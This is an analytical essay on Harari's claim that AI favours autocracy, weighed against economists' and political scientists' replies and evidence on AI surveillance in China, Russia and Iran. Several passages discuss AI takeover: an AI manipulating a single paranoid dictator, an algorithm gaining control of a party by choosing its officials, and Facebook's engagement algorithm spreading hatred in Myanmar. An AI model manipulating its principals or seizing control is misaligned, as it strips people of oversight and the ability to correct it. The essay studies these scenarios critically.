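# Does AI favor autocracy? Harari's argument and the replies to it

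## What Harari argues, and how his argument changed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human judgment, such as recognizing a face, translating a sentence or deciding who gets a loan. Democracies use it, and so do autocracies, which are states ruled by one person or a small group that voters cannot remove. Scholars disagree about which kind of state AI helps more. One widely read answer comes from Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens* and whose books have sold more than 50 million copies.

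Harari gave that answer in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), an essay in *The Atlantic* adapted from his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. Democracies, he wrote, are "blips in history," and their success in the 20th century depended on technological conditions that AI could end. In his 2024 book *Nexus*, he argued that dictators have reasons of their own to fear AI, and he dropped the essay's assumption that AI will do what its owners tell it.

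### The four claims of 2018

The essay begins by arguing that ordinary people in the 20th century turned their vital role in the economy into political power. Older machines competed with them mainly in manual skills. AI also competes in cognitive skills, and Harari knows of no third kind of skill in which people will always keep an edge. His example is AlphaZero, a Google program that taught itself chess in four hours. In December 2017 it played 100 games against the former computer champion, Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Harari thinks a "useless class" might emerge by 2050, and that people who have lost their economic value might then lose their political power. The last step assumes that rulers share power only with people whose work they need, and Harari mostly doesn't argue for this. He does contrast the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions, which people vital to the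 economy made to gain power, with Brexit and Donald Trump's rise, which drew many people who still had votes but feared losing their economic worth.

Harari argues that AI removes an old limit on surveillance, the shortage of people to do the watching. In a later interview, SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he said that communist Romania's secret police had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers and still could not follow everyone all the time. His 2018 essay gives one real example and one imaginary one. In the occupied West Bank, he writes, Israeli cameras, drones, microphones and spy software track phone calls, Facebook posts and journeys, and algorithms pick out suspects, so surprisingly few soldiers control about 2.5 million Palestinians. In October 2017, a Palestinian laborer there posted a picture of himself next to a bulldozer with the words "Good morning!" in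 Arabic. Facebook's software read the phrase as "Hurt them," and Israeli forces arrested the man, then released him once they had found the error. Harari presents the case as a preview of what billions of people may experience. It is an odd example of the power of such systems, since the software flagged an innocent person as a threat and people had to catch the mistake. In the imaginary example, a future North Korea makes its citizens wear bracelets that record blood pressure and brain activity, and anyone whose readings show anger at a picture of Kim Jong Un could be in a labor camp the next day.

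Harari then suggests that rulers may not need such methods. If someone learns to manipulate human feelings reliably, cheaply and at scale, elections can continue while the public has less and less control, and democratic politics becomes "an emotional puppet show." He points to hackers who had already exploited voters' prejudices in recent elections and referendums, though how well such manipulation works is a separate empirical question.

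He saves what he calls the biggest and most frightening effect for last. This is the data-processing argument, and it runs as follows:

1. Democracy distributes information and decisions among many people and institutions. Dictatorship concentrates both in one place.
2. With 20th-century technology nobody at the center could process all the information fast enough to decide well. This is one reason the Soviet economy lagged far behind the American one.
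3. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, works better when it has more data.
4. A government that disregards privacy can put more data in one place than a government that respects it.
5. So AI may make centralized systems more efficient than distributed ones.

Harari illustrates the third and fourth steps by comparing a database that holds all the information on a billion people with one that respects privacy and holds partial information on a million. He argues that the first will yield much better algorithms. The example favors the first database in two ways, because it covers more people and its records are more complete. On this reasoning, a government that ordered all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and to hand over their medical records would gain an immense advantage in medical research. Economists and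 political scientists have attacked the step from better algorithms to better government.

Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. Economic irrelevance, surveillance and manipulation would all strengthen rulers against the people they rule, and economic irrelevance and manipulation could weaken a democracy from within even if no dictatorship became more efficient. The data-processing argument is about competition between states, and a regime could watch everyone perfectly and still run a poor economy.

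Harari's remedies follow mainly from the data-processing argument. He wants governments to regulate the ownership of data so that too much of it does not end up in too few hands, and he wants people to find ways to keep distributed processing more efficient than centralized processing. He admits that regulating ownership is hard because data, unlike land or factories, can be in many places at once and anyone can copy it. He is also wary of letting governments nationalize data, since governments that are too powerful are the danger he is writing about. He does not mention that his two remedies conflict if pooling data really does produce better algorithms, because a democracy that forbids pooling would then give up some efficiency. Distributed systems would need some other advantage to make up the loss, and in 2018 Harari did not name one.

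### Truth, order and correction in *Nexus*

Harari begins *Nexus* (2024) by attacking what he calls the naive view of information: that more information leads to truth, and truth to both power and wisdom. Ronald Reagan took a similar view in June 1989, when he predicted that the microchip would soon bring down totalitarian control. Harari thinks this misunderstands how large groups of people cooperate. They need some truth, because a bomb whose designers ignore physics will not explode. They also need order, because the same bomb takes millions of miners, builders and farmers, and a shared story gets them to work together even if it is false. Truth is hard to find, complicated and often painful, while fiction is easy to invent and can be as simple and flattering as its author likes. So a regime founded on lies can last. Harari points out that Nazism and Stalinism were among the strongest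 networks humans ever created, and he warns against assuming that their successors must fail.

Democracies instead have self-correcting mechanisms, which Harari describes in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, his interview with Gardels about the book. These are institutions, such as a free press, courts and elections, that find and repair the errors of those in power. Elections are not enough without the other institutions. In Russia and Venezuela, he says, leaders who came to power through elections did not want to give it up, and a government that controls the courts and the media can manipulate the results.

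In 2018 Harari made the data-processing argument in his own voice, but in the Harari and Gardels interview he calls it "one prominent hypothesis" and names a weakness. An AI at the center of a state may process more information than any committee could, but it is still fallible, and nobody around it has the standing to correct it. He says such a "Leninist AI" will sooner or later make a terrible mistake. He has not abandoned the older claim, however, and told SpotMedia that replacing Soviet-style officials with AI might make centralized networks superior. The two statements can both be true if a centralized system with AI usually makes better decisions than a decentralized one but also makes worse mistakes. Which system is better overall would then depend on how often those mistakes happen, and Harari gives no estimate of that.

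Harari's account of the threat to democracy also changed. The 2018 essay was mainly about who holds the data, while *Nexus* is as much about who takes part in public conversation. In his later work, he describes democracy as a conversation among large numbers of people, which grew beyond cities and tribes only when newspapers, radio and television let millions take part. He told SpotMedia that this conversation collapses if bots and algorithms supply most of the voices, so he would outlaw software that poses as a person.

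### Why dictators should be afraid

Harari sets out the other half of his case in chapter 10 of *Nexus* and in a WIRED article, "Dictatorships Will Be Vulnerable to Algorithms." Part of it concerns censorship. Dictatorships rely on fear, and bots are immune to it, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus*. A person who has seen a neighbor arrested learns what not to write, but a chatbot can't be jailed. It may also take a constitution's promises literally. Citizens of a dictatorship that guarantees free speech on paper know from experience that the guarantee is empty, but a program that has learned from the text lacks that experience. Still, a regime can block the chatbot or threaten the company that runs it, so this is more a nuisance to a censor than a grave danger.

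Harari sees a takeover from inside as the mortal danger to an autocrat. In the Harari and Gardels interview, he says that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but that subordinates, including generals, governors, wives and cousins, assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. An autocrat who hands real decisions to an AI is giving power to a subordinate more capable than any of these. Harari told SpotMedia that to take control of a highly centralized system, an AI needs to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual." An AI that had learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large corporations. In *Nexus*, according to SuperSummary, he calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield," and he presents the scenario as a warning, not a prediction. He adds that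 a dictator could protect himself by building institutions to supervise the AI, but institutions strong enough to do that could also limit the dictator.

Harari made this argument before the book, in a conversation on June 30, 2020 with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. In the transcript, Harari, Tang and Ohlhaver's *To Be or not to Be Hacked* (2020), he said that dictatorships are "far more vulnerable" to algorithmic takeover. The transcript, which Barmé's *Viral Alarm* (2020) reproduces, has a more detailed scenario than the later interviews. In it, the Chinese Communist Party lets an algorithm choose lower-ranking officials in cities and local branches, but not the members of the Politburo, because that would be "too political." The algorithm follows all 80 million party members and learns from experience. Soon nobody in the party understands why it promotes one person over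 another, but they trust it. If the Politburo later decides that things have gone too far, it is too late, because the algorithm has already picked everyone below them. Harari said that the only thing missing was enough trust at the top, and that a handful of leaders are easier to convince than millions of voters.

### From obedient weapon to agent

All this is hard to reconcile with the 2018 essay, in which Harari told readers to set aside science fiction about rebellious robots and to fear AI because it "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel." He called it "a tool and a weapon." He reasoned that rebellion requires consciousness, and that AI shows no sign of developing consciousness as it grows more intelligent.

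He still doubts that computers are moving toward consciousness, but he no longer thinks that a lack of consciousness makes them obedient. He returns to the case of Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, where Facebook gave its algorithms the seemingly harmless goal of keeping people on the site longer. He told SpotMedia that the algorithms found by trial and error that hatred and outrage did this best, and that they spread conspiracy theories that fueled the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya minority. He cites an estimate from Facebook's own research that the software, not the viewer, had started 53 percent of the videos watched in the country. Nobody at Facebook had ordered the algorithms to spread this material, and they had not rebelled. Harari calls the episode a turning point in his thinking, which is a little puzzling because he wrote the line about permanent obedience afterwards.

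The change is also less abrupt than the two quotations suggest. A later part of the 2018 essay describes people handing authority to algorithms because the algorithms give good answers, as billions already do when they search with Google. The Communist Party scenario of 2020 applies the same process to a ruling committee. By then, Harari no longer believed that the people at the top were exempt from it.

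He has hardened this view since then. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for an American bookseller, he names loss of control over the technology as the main risk. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, as recorded in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he described AI as a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. He compared those who deploy it to Vortigern, the 5th-century British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries against his enemies and lost the country to them. In another talk, *The next 50 years* (2026), he mocked Silicon Valley for promising a god that will also be our slave. Yet in the same talk he returned to his 2018 picture of AI as an obedient weapon, warning of empires that keep central control of the world's digital systems and can switch off what they export.

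The two pictures limit each other, because AI endangers a dictator only to the extent that it doesn't do what he wants, and to that extent his surveillance is also less reliable and the promised gain in efficiency is smaller. A Deccan Herald review, *Will AI shape our political future*, describes the autocrat's position in AI safety terms as an alignment problem, the difficulty of making a system pursue the aims its makers intended. It argues that a surveillance system powerful enough to crush all resistance is also powerful enough to act against him. This is little comfort to his subjects, because an AI that turned him into a puppet would also take over his surveillance system.

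### How strong is the takeover argument?

The Roman evidence is weaker than it seems. It shows that palace coups were more common than democratic revolutions in an empire where democratic revolution was hardly possible, and a fair count would also include the revolts that ended communist rule across Eastern Europe in 1989. The treacherous generals also wanted the throne, and an AI would need a similar aim, or a goal that power happens to serve, to flatter and deceive its way to power. The 2020 version of the argument is better because it doesn't require the AI to have either, only that officials stop checking a system that is usually right.

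Autocrats probably would not stop checking. They distrust their subordinates, and many have set rival security services to watch one another. A cautious ruler could do the same with software, running several systems against each other and making important appointments himself. The party leaders Harari describes already do some of this when they keep the algorithm away from the Politburo. His best reply is that such precautions have often failed against human courtiers, who learned to use the ruler's suspicion to steer him, and a more capable adviser could do so more easily.

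Harari may also be too confident in democracies. The many institutions that could resist an AI protect a country only while they stay independent, and in Russia and Venezuela, his own examples, they did not. He has also described a prime minister, who could be the leader of a democracy, whose algorithm warns of a coming financial crisis and recommends a remedy that no human brain can check. And in the Harari and Gardels interview, after making the case about paranoid rulers, he predicts that AI will take over human systems through countless "AI bureaucrats" in banks, armies, schools and hospitals. Decentralization is a weak defense if AI enters all these institutions at once, especially if most of them buy it from the same few companies. Dictatorships may well be easier to capture, because there is less to capture, but the difference is probably smaller than Harari's contrast between one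 paranoid man and the whole American constitution suggests.

An autocrat can guard against his own AI with rival systems and human reviewers, but each one slows decisions and divides the information that was supposed to be held in one place. A dictator who protects himself properly therefore gives up part of the advantage that Harari predicted for him in 2018. How much that hurts him depends on how large the advantage of central processing was to begin with.

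## Can central data processing beat distributed decision making?

Many socialist economists would have agreed with Harari that slow information processing held back the Soviet economy. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network in 1962 to allocate the Soviet Union's resources, which alarmed Washington enough for the CIA to create a task force. The Polish economist Oskar Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and thought a computer could solve its equations in less than half a second. Glushkov's network was never tested because the Soviet authorities balked at the cost, more than a trillion dollars in today's money.

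If central planners were held back by a shortage of computing power, AI may well end that shortage. But an older argument about planning holds that they lacked local knowledge, which is spread among many people.

### What the center does not know

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that planners lack the knowledge they need, not just the means to process it. He conceded that well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place." A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Such facts change daily, and statistics leave them out because statisticians have to group things that differ in place or quality, though those differences may matter to the decision. Hayek concluded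 that the people with this local knowledge have to make the decisions.

They still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought that prices supply this information. If a source of tin disappears or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Users everywhere then economize on tin and look for substitutes, though hardly any of them know why the price rose, and no central office has to collect the reasons. Prices carry this information only because buyers and sellers are free to refuse a trade, so a planner who abolishes the market also loses the information.

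Some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody takes a risk. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. Someone relying on a database of every answer consumers had given would have decided against it.

Hayek's distinction helps sort Harari's own examples. Medical researchers look for general rules, so even on Hayek's view a state could gain from pooling everyone's DNA and medical records. It doesn't follow that the same state could decide well which restaurants should open or what the next Walkman should be.

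### Can AI collect local knowledge?

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's argument in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that a company can copy and move, and it lets headquarters process far more of it. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customer always buys peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's systems in Bentonville, Arkansas, can now identify that customer from checkout records.

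Their model describes a company with a headquarters and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café has more reason to put effort into learning the neighborhood's tastes, since she keeps some of the benefit if she falls out with headquarters. If nobody else can acquire that knowledge, she should own the café. If AI can transfer it, the answer depends on two quantities. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters directs the cafés together. Local autonomy, α, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the value of that effort she could realize alone. With two managers, central ownership is certain to be better if

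λ > 1 + 3α

If she could realize a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to multiply the return on her effort by more than 1.6. When there are N identical managers and headquarters can process information about only K cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

With 100 cafés, capacity for ten of them and the same α, the multiplier has to exceed about 12. If AI raises the capacity to all 100, the multiplier has to exceed only about 1.2. This is close to a formal version of Harari's claim that the center failed because it couldn't process enough information.

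Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early support in retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to set when each shop mixed dough and handed out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to its Bentonville headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of the market in the 1970s and now have more than 40 percent. But much of this happened before modern AI, and all of it involved companies competing in a market. Walmart can see its rivals' prices and loses customers if it stocks the wrong goods, whereas a state that planned the whole economy would have no rival to learn from.

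The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move outward from the center. Much of a restaurant chain's expertise, in marketing or supply chains, is at headquarters, while a manual already sets out how to run a branch. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand as well as a large company does and might no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can travel in both directions, but expect centralized decisions to work better where coordination matters a great deal. They also admit that AI does worse on rare cases and that local decisions may be better in turbulent periods. This is a large concession, because Hayek thought that economic problems arise only from change.

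Hayek's argument from unspoken skill is weaker than it was. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that no theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill, but cars now drive themselves, as the Cosmos Institute acknowledges. The Walkman is a harder case for the planner because there was nothing to record. Heng-fu Zou (2025) adds in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* that people have reasons to deceive a planner and to game whatever the planner measures. Walmart's data come from customers spending their own money, whereas a ministry's data often come from officials whose careers depend on the figures.

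Accurate data would not make a ruler benevolent either. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) points out that a failure of computation did not cause the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as he could.

### Does more data make better AI?

The computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee has called data the new oil and China the new OPEC. The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace quote the comparison in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) to dispute the thinking behind it. Some evidence supports Lee. The economist David Yang and his colleagues found that police surveillance data gave Chinese companies an edge in facial recognition, according to Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022).

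Facial recognition is a favorable case, though, because police cameras record what the software has to recognize. Data gathered for one purpose may be of little use for another. Farrell and colleagues observe that Netflix's model of its users is almost certainly unlike Amazon's, even for the same people. The political scientist Eddie Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, notes that general-purpose chatbots learn from billions of texts from around the world. A large population therefore doesn't give a country's companies an exclusive supply of data like the supply of oil that OPEC's members have. Data is also only one of several inputs. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research showing that models improve along a power law as developers add data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Under a power law, each doubling of the data brings a smaller improvement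 than the last.

When Acemoglu wrote in 2023, Google and Microsoft were leading the development of generative AI. American companies still make the strongest public models in late 2026, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. If a huge population and weak privacy protection were decisive, China would be ahead. But the gap doesn't show that dictatorship is bad for AI, because American export controls limit the advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, and so their computing power for training. The United States also has strong universities and a skilled workforce, which it could have under several kinds of government. Chinese companies have come close despite the controls, so authoritarian rule evidently doesn't prevent a country from building good models. The ranking also doesn't show whether Harari's database of a billion people would be worth having, since neither country's models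 needed a government's files on its citizens.

### What people hide from a dictator

A bigger database helps a government less if the people supplying the data are afraid to be honest. Farrell and colleagues center their reply to Harari on this point, and name him as a leading proponent of the view that AI favors tyranny. Governments need feedback on whether their policies work and what people think of them. Democracies get it from elections, opposition parties and the press, though all of these can mislead. An autocrat who silences critics to stay in power loses much of this feedback.

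Machine learning also depends on feedback, since a program makes a guess, compares it with the result and adjusts. This goes wrong when the guess affects the result. Suppose the police train software on arrest records to find likely dissidents. It will flag the groups they already arrest, they will arrest more people from those groups, and the new records will seem to confirm the software's predictions. The same thing happens in democracies, but Farrell and colleagues argue that people there can see the bias and protest with some chance of success. In an autocracy, the leader's ideology shapes what the software is built to find and how officials interpret the output, so the results repeat his prejudices while looking like a neutral calculation.

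Their best example involves very little AI. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting disease. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities did not use it. They punished Li Wenliang, the doctor who first reported a SARS-like illness, and kept announcing "no new cases" until important local political meetings were over. Beijing had a central system, but the people who were supposed to enter the data had reasons not to. Once Beijing took over the response, it held infections down by force for a long time, so a badly informed central government can still be powerful.

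China's campaign against rural poverty went wrong in another way. President Xi Jinping presented it as a victory for big data and AI, but some officials had met their targets by pushing poor people out of their rural homes and into city apartments, where they fell back into poverty. The numbers could therefore be correct when recorded but still misleading. Xi later expressed doubts about "uniform quantitative targets," so the bad news did reach him, though late.

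Officials distort reports because their superiors judge them by the reports. *Juking the Stats*, an article on information problems in China, explains that a hierarchical regime can use economic statistics to monitor lower officials without expensive audits. For decades, China promoted local officials for fast growth, and they often manipulated the figures. AI could make this harder by comparing a county's reported output with its electricity use or with satellite images. But somebody has to run the comparison and take the result to a superior who may have already praised the county. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a paper that models decision making under dictatorship, suggests that this problem grows with repression. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose, so he values loyalty over competence and makes more mistakes. AI may make repression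 cheaper, which could strengthen that tendency.

Ordinary citizens distort information too, by hiding their real opinions in public when stating them is dangerous. Social scientists call this preference falsification, and satellites cannot reveal those opinions. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell admits that the essay he wrote with two co-authors had offered only "plausibility claims" and welcomes a proper test by Eddie Yang. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored their political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company had used. He then ran simulations of how well AI could learn to censor from such material. Giving it more posts from the censored network barely helped. Yang's later summary of the research, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, reports that accuracy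 falls as repression increases, especially during political crises, when censors need it most.

Data from abroad is a partial remedy. Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote what Weibo's users avoided. Yang and Roberts (2023) write in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that open speech in democracies helps dictators to censor, while censorship and propaganda affect AI that democracies build. The remedy is limited because people in China use coded expressions that may not resemble anything on Western platforms, as a Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary points out. Autocrats also have older ways to learn what people think, including petitions and opinion polls that only officials may read.

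Yang's experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that a dictator can simply collect more data, but it measures how well software recognizes forbidden speech. It is weaker evidence about ports, power grids or hospitals, where a government can often measure what it needs without asking anyone's opinion. Ignorance also doesn't reliably bring a regime down. Farrell and colleagues recall China's famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed some 30 million people while provincial officials hid the true figures. The Communist Party has remained in power ever since.

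### Damage to feedback in democracies

Democracies can lose feedback too. During a dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, contractors for large telecommunications companies flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with bogus comments using stolen email addresses. The fraud was easy to spot because tens of thousands of comments were nearly identical. A language model could write 20,000 different comments in the style of swing voters, and Farrell and colleagues expected that online comment systems would not survive this.

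An agency can ask commenters to prove who they are, or weigh their arguments and ignore the number of comments. Elections are safer because bots can't easily vote, but officials learn little about public opinion on a particular regulation from an election every few years, so they also need comments. An autocrat who floods his own country's social media with bots has a worse problem, because he makes it harder for himself to find out what the public believes as well as for opponents to organize, and he can't use honest election results to correct his view.

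Farrell and colleagues worry less than Harari that algorithms change what citizens want. They cite research suggesting that YouTube leads people who search for extreme videos to more of them, while people with no such interest rarely follow the recommendations. That research is about recommending videos, and a chatbot that can argue with a voter may have different effects.

Companies could also do some of the centralizing that Harari feared from states. Acemoglu can easily imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from the same model. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that firms with concentrated economic power can lobby governments, and that some of them also control what people read. A democracy could lose its distributed information processing this way even if no dictatorship outperformed it. Acemoglu concludes that keeping information decentralized may now require more regulation,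 a conclusion many of Hayek's admirers would dislike.

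## Does AI tighten a ruler's hold on the population?

Harari's claim about surveillance could be right even if central planning never works, because a ruler who manages the economy badly can still keep power if he can stop people from organizing against him. The most careful measurement uses Chinese data from before chatbots such as ChatGPT. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that facial-recognition software helped Chinese police suppress protest, and that selling it to the police made its developers more innovative.

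### Facial recognition and protest in China

The economists searched a global database of news reports and found 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. These were protests, political demands and threats, such as threats to boycott. They also collected 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and picked out those between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

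Police bought more of this software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. They had hardly risen before the unrest. But something else, such as an economic slump, might have affected both protests and police budgets, so the economists used the weather as a cause of unrest unrelated to the economy or police budgets. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people protest on a particular day, but only if they already want to protest. The economists therefore combined 18 weather measures with a record of whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. When they counted only the unrest that this combination predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

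Finding out whether the software worked was harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues compared how strongly the same protest-friendly conditions raised unrest in prefectures with different amounts of police AI. An extra standard deviation of accumulated police AI cut the effect of those conditions by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone had no measurable effect. Neither did AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought, which counts against the explanation that competent local governments both buy more technology and have fewer protests.

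The estimate of a quarter is not precise. In the simplest version of the analysis, it is statistically significant only at the looser 10 percent level, though it reaches the usual 5 percent level once the economists allow for population. Unlike the weather, the AI purchases were not random, and a police force that buys AI may also recruit more informers. Beraja and colleagues checked for differences in police hiring and in politicians' career incentives, and neither explained the result. They could count only unrest that reached the news, but they note that Chinese censors generally leave local unrest alone, and the result was similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. The data also cannot distinguish protests that police prevented by finding the organizers from protests that never began because people were afraid. If fear kept people from protesting, rulers might be hiding discontent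 from themselves, which is again the problem of preference falsification.

The companies gained too. After a first contract with a security agency in an area of recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 49 percent, and about half were for commercial customers. It was also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, in an industry where few companies exported. The title *AI-tocracy* refers to a loop in which autocrats buy AI, the AI protects them, and their purchases improve it. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. Since they studied only facial recognition, they could not tell whether the boom drew talent away from other fields. Beraja told MIT News that the results do not contradict earlier research finding that democratic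 institutions produce more growth over time.

More recent evidence shows police using similar tools elsewhere, but does not measure their effect. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems in six countries. Moscow introduced one of them, Sfera, as a way for metro passengers to pay with their faces. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. They also arrested former protesters shortly before major holidays, before any protest had begun. This supports Harari's fear that a convenient service can become an instrument of control, but case studies cannot show how many protests Sfera prevented, and they provide little evidence about what language models add.

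### The calibration dilemma

Recognizing a face is easier than predicting who will rebel. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that prediction forces an autocrat into a "calibration dilemma." A system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which it flags them. If the regime lowers the threshold, the system flags more innocent people, and arresting them creates grievances and teaches everyone that obedience won't protect them. If the regime raises the threshold, the system misses more real opponents.

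False positives are especially numerous when the base rate, the share of people who really are threats, is very low. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans one million people, ten of whom are real threats. Suppose that "99 percent accurate" means that it flags 99 percent of threats and clears 99 percent of everyone else. It then flags

- 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 real threats
- 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 innocent people

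Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. The police can investigate all 10,000 flagged people, which is expensive and makes enemies, or ignore most of the flags, which leaves the system mostly unused.

Better AI can make the dilemma much less severe without removing it, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic." A second check that was also 99 percent accurate, and made its mistakes independently of the first, would clear all but about 100 of the 10,000 innocent people and still keep nearly all ten threats. A single system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would do about as well. The police would still have to choose a threshold, but investigating 110 people is a routine job for a security service.

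But real checks are rarely independent. A labor lawyer who meets angry workers and uses encrypted messages may look like an organizer to any software and to a human officer. If the second check repeats half of the first one's mistakes, 5,000 innocent people remain on the list. The regime would also struggle to find out how accurate its system is. It can test face recognition against identity papers, but once it has locked up everyone on the list, it cannot learn which of them would have rebelled.

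The base rate also depends on whom the regime is looking for. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a powerful AI that reads all of a country's electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never say so openly. Disagreement is much more common than rebellion. If 200,000 of the million people disagree, a 99 percent accurate system would flag 198,000 of them and wrongly flag only 8,000 others.

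| Search among one million people | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 threats, one check | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 threats, two independent checks | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 threats, second check repeats half the mistakes | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 200,000 people who disagree, one check | 198,000 | 8,000 | 96% |

A government would need enormous effort to jail everyone on the last list, but it could easily deny them promotions, passports or university places. Software may not reach 99 percent, however, because people who expect a machine to read their messages will change what they write.

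Some regimes also do not mind false positives very much. In Xinjiang, the region in western China where the government has detained Uyghurs in large numbers, the police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Its advanced sensors collect data that include biometric, medical, location and communications records. Sania and colleagues report that its signs of criminality have included emotions and changes in facial expression, and that simple rules, not machine learning, determine who is detained. A government that treats a whole minority as suspect hardly considers it an error to detain an innocent member. The political damage that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe is greatest when the victims belong to groups whose support the regime needs, and much smaller when they belong to a minority that the majority fears or ignores.

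### How people respond

People change their behavior once they know what the software looks for. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe citizens who use coded language, leave their phones at home or move to private chats. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and activists in Russia tried makeup designed to confuse facial recognition. A model trained on last year's behavior then becomes less accurate, and the police have to retrain it. But surveillance can help a regime even when its opponents know how to evade it, because a group that avoids phones and public posts is harder for potential members to find, as well as for the police.

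Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example of the dilemma is China's health codes. During the pandemic, each person had a green, yellow or red code that could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. Errors sent some people into quarantine with no workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan Province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from traveling to protest about their frozen savings. In the White Paper protests that November, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, and some made political demands. On December 7, Beijing announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began, while the authorities detained or pressured some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash," in which a regime tightens its controls until they cause a backlash and then abruptly loosens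 them.

The episode is weaker evidence about predictive AI than they suggest. The health codes were meant to find infection, not dissent, and officials in Henan had apparently set the red codes on purpose, so those were not statistical errors. People were angry mainly about lockdowns, which a government could have enforced with paper passes. Economic strain was also pushing Beijing to change course. The protests are better evidence that surveillance built to pick out individuals works less well when many people act at once. *AI-tocracy*, whose data end in 2020, is compatible with this, since it found that the software weakened the usual triggers of unrest by only a quarter.

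Iran is a harder test because its cameras were used specifically to catch disobedience. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the law requiring them to cover their hair. Many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since the 1979 revolution. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. The cameras could presumably recognize uncovered heads well enough, but they failed because the state could not punish everyone they detected.

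These cases fit Anastasopoulos and Lian's distinction between finding people whom the police already suspect, which AI does well, and picking future opponents out of millions of strangers, which it does much worse. Moscow's holiday arrests needed only a list of past protesters and a camera that could find them, not sophisticated prediction. The Chinese software that Beraja and colleagues studied also recognizes faces. So a regime can use AI to make a second protest riskier than the first, since anyone who attends the first may end up on file. AI gives the regime much less protection against a sudden grievance that brings out people with no record.

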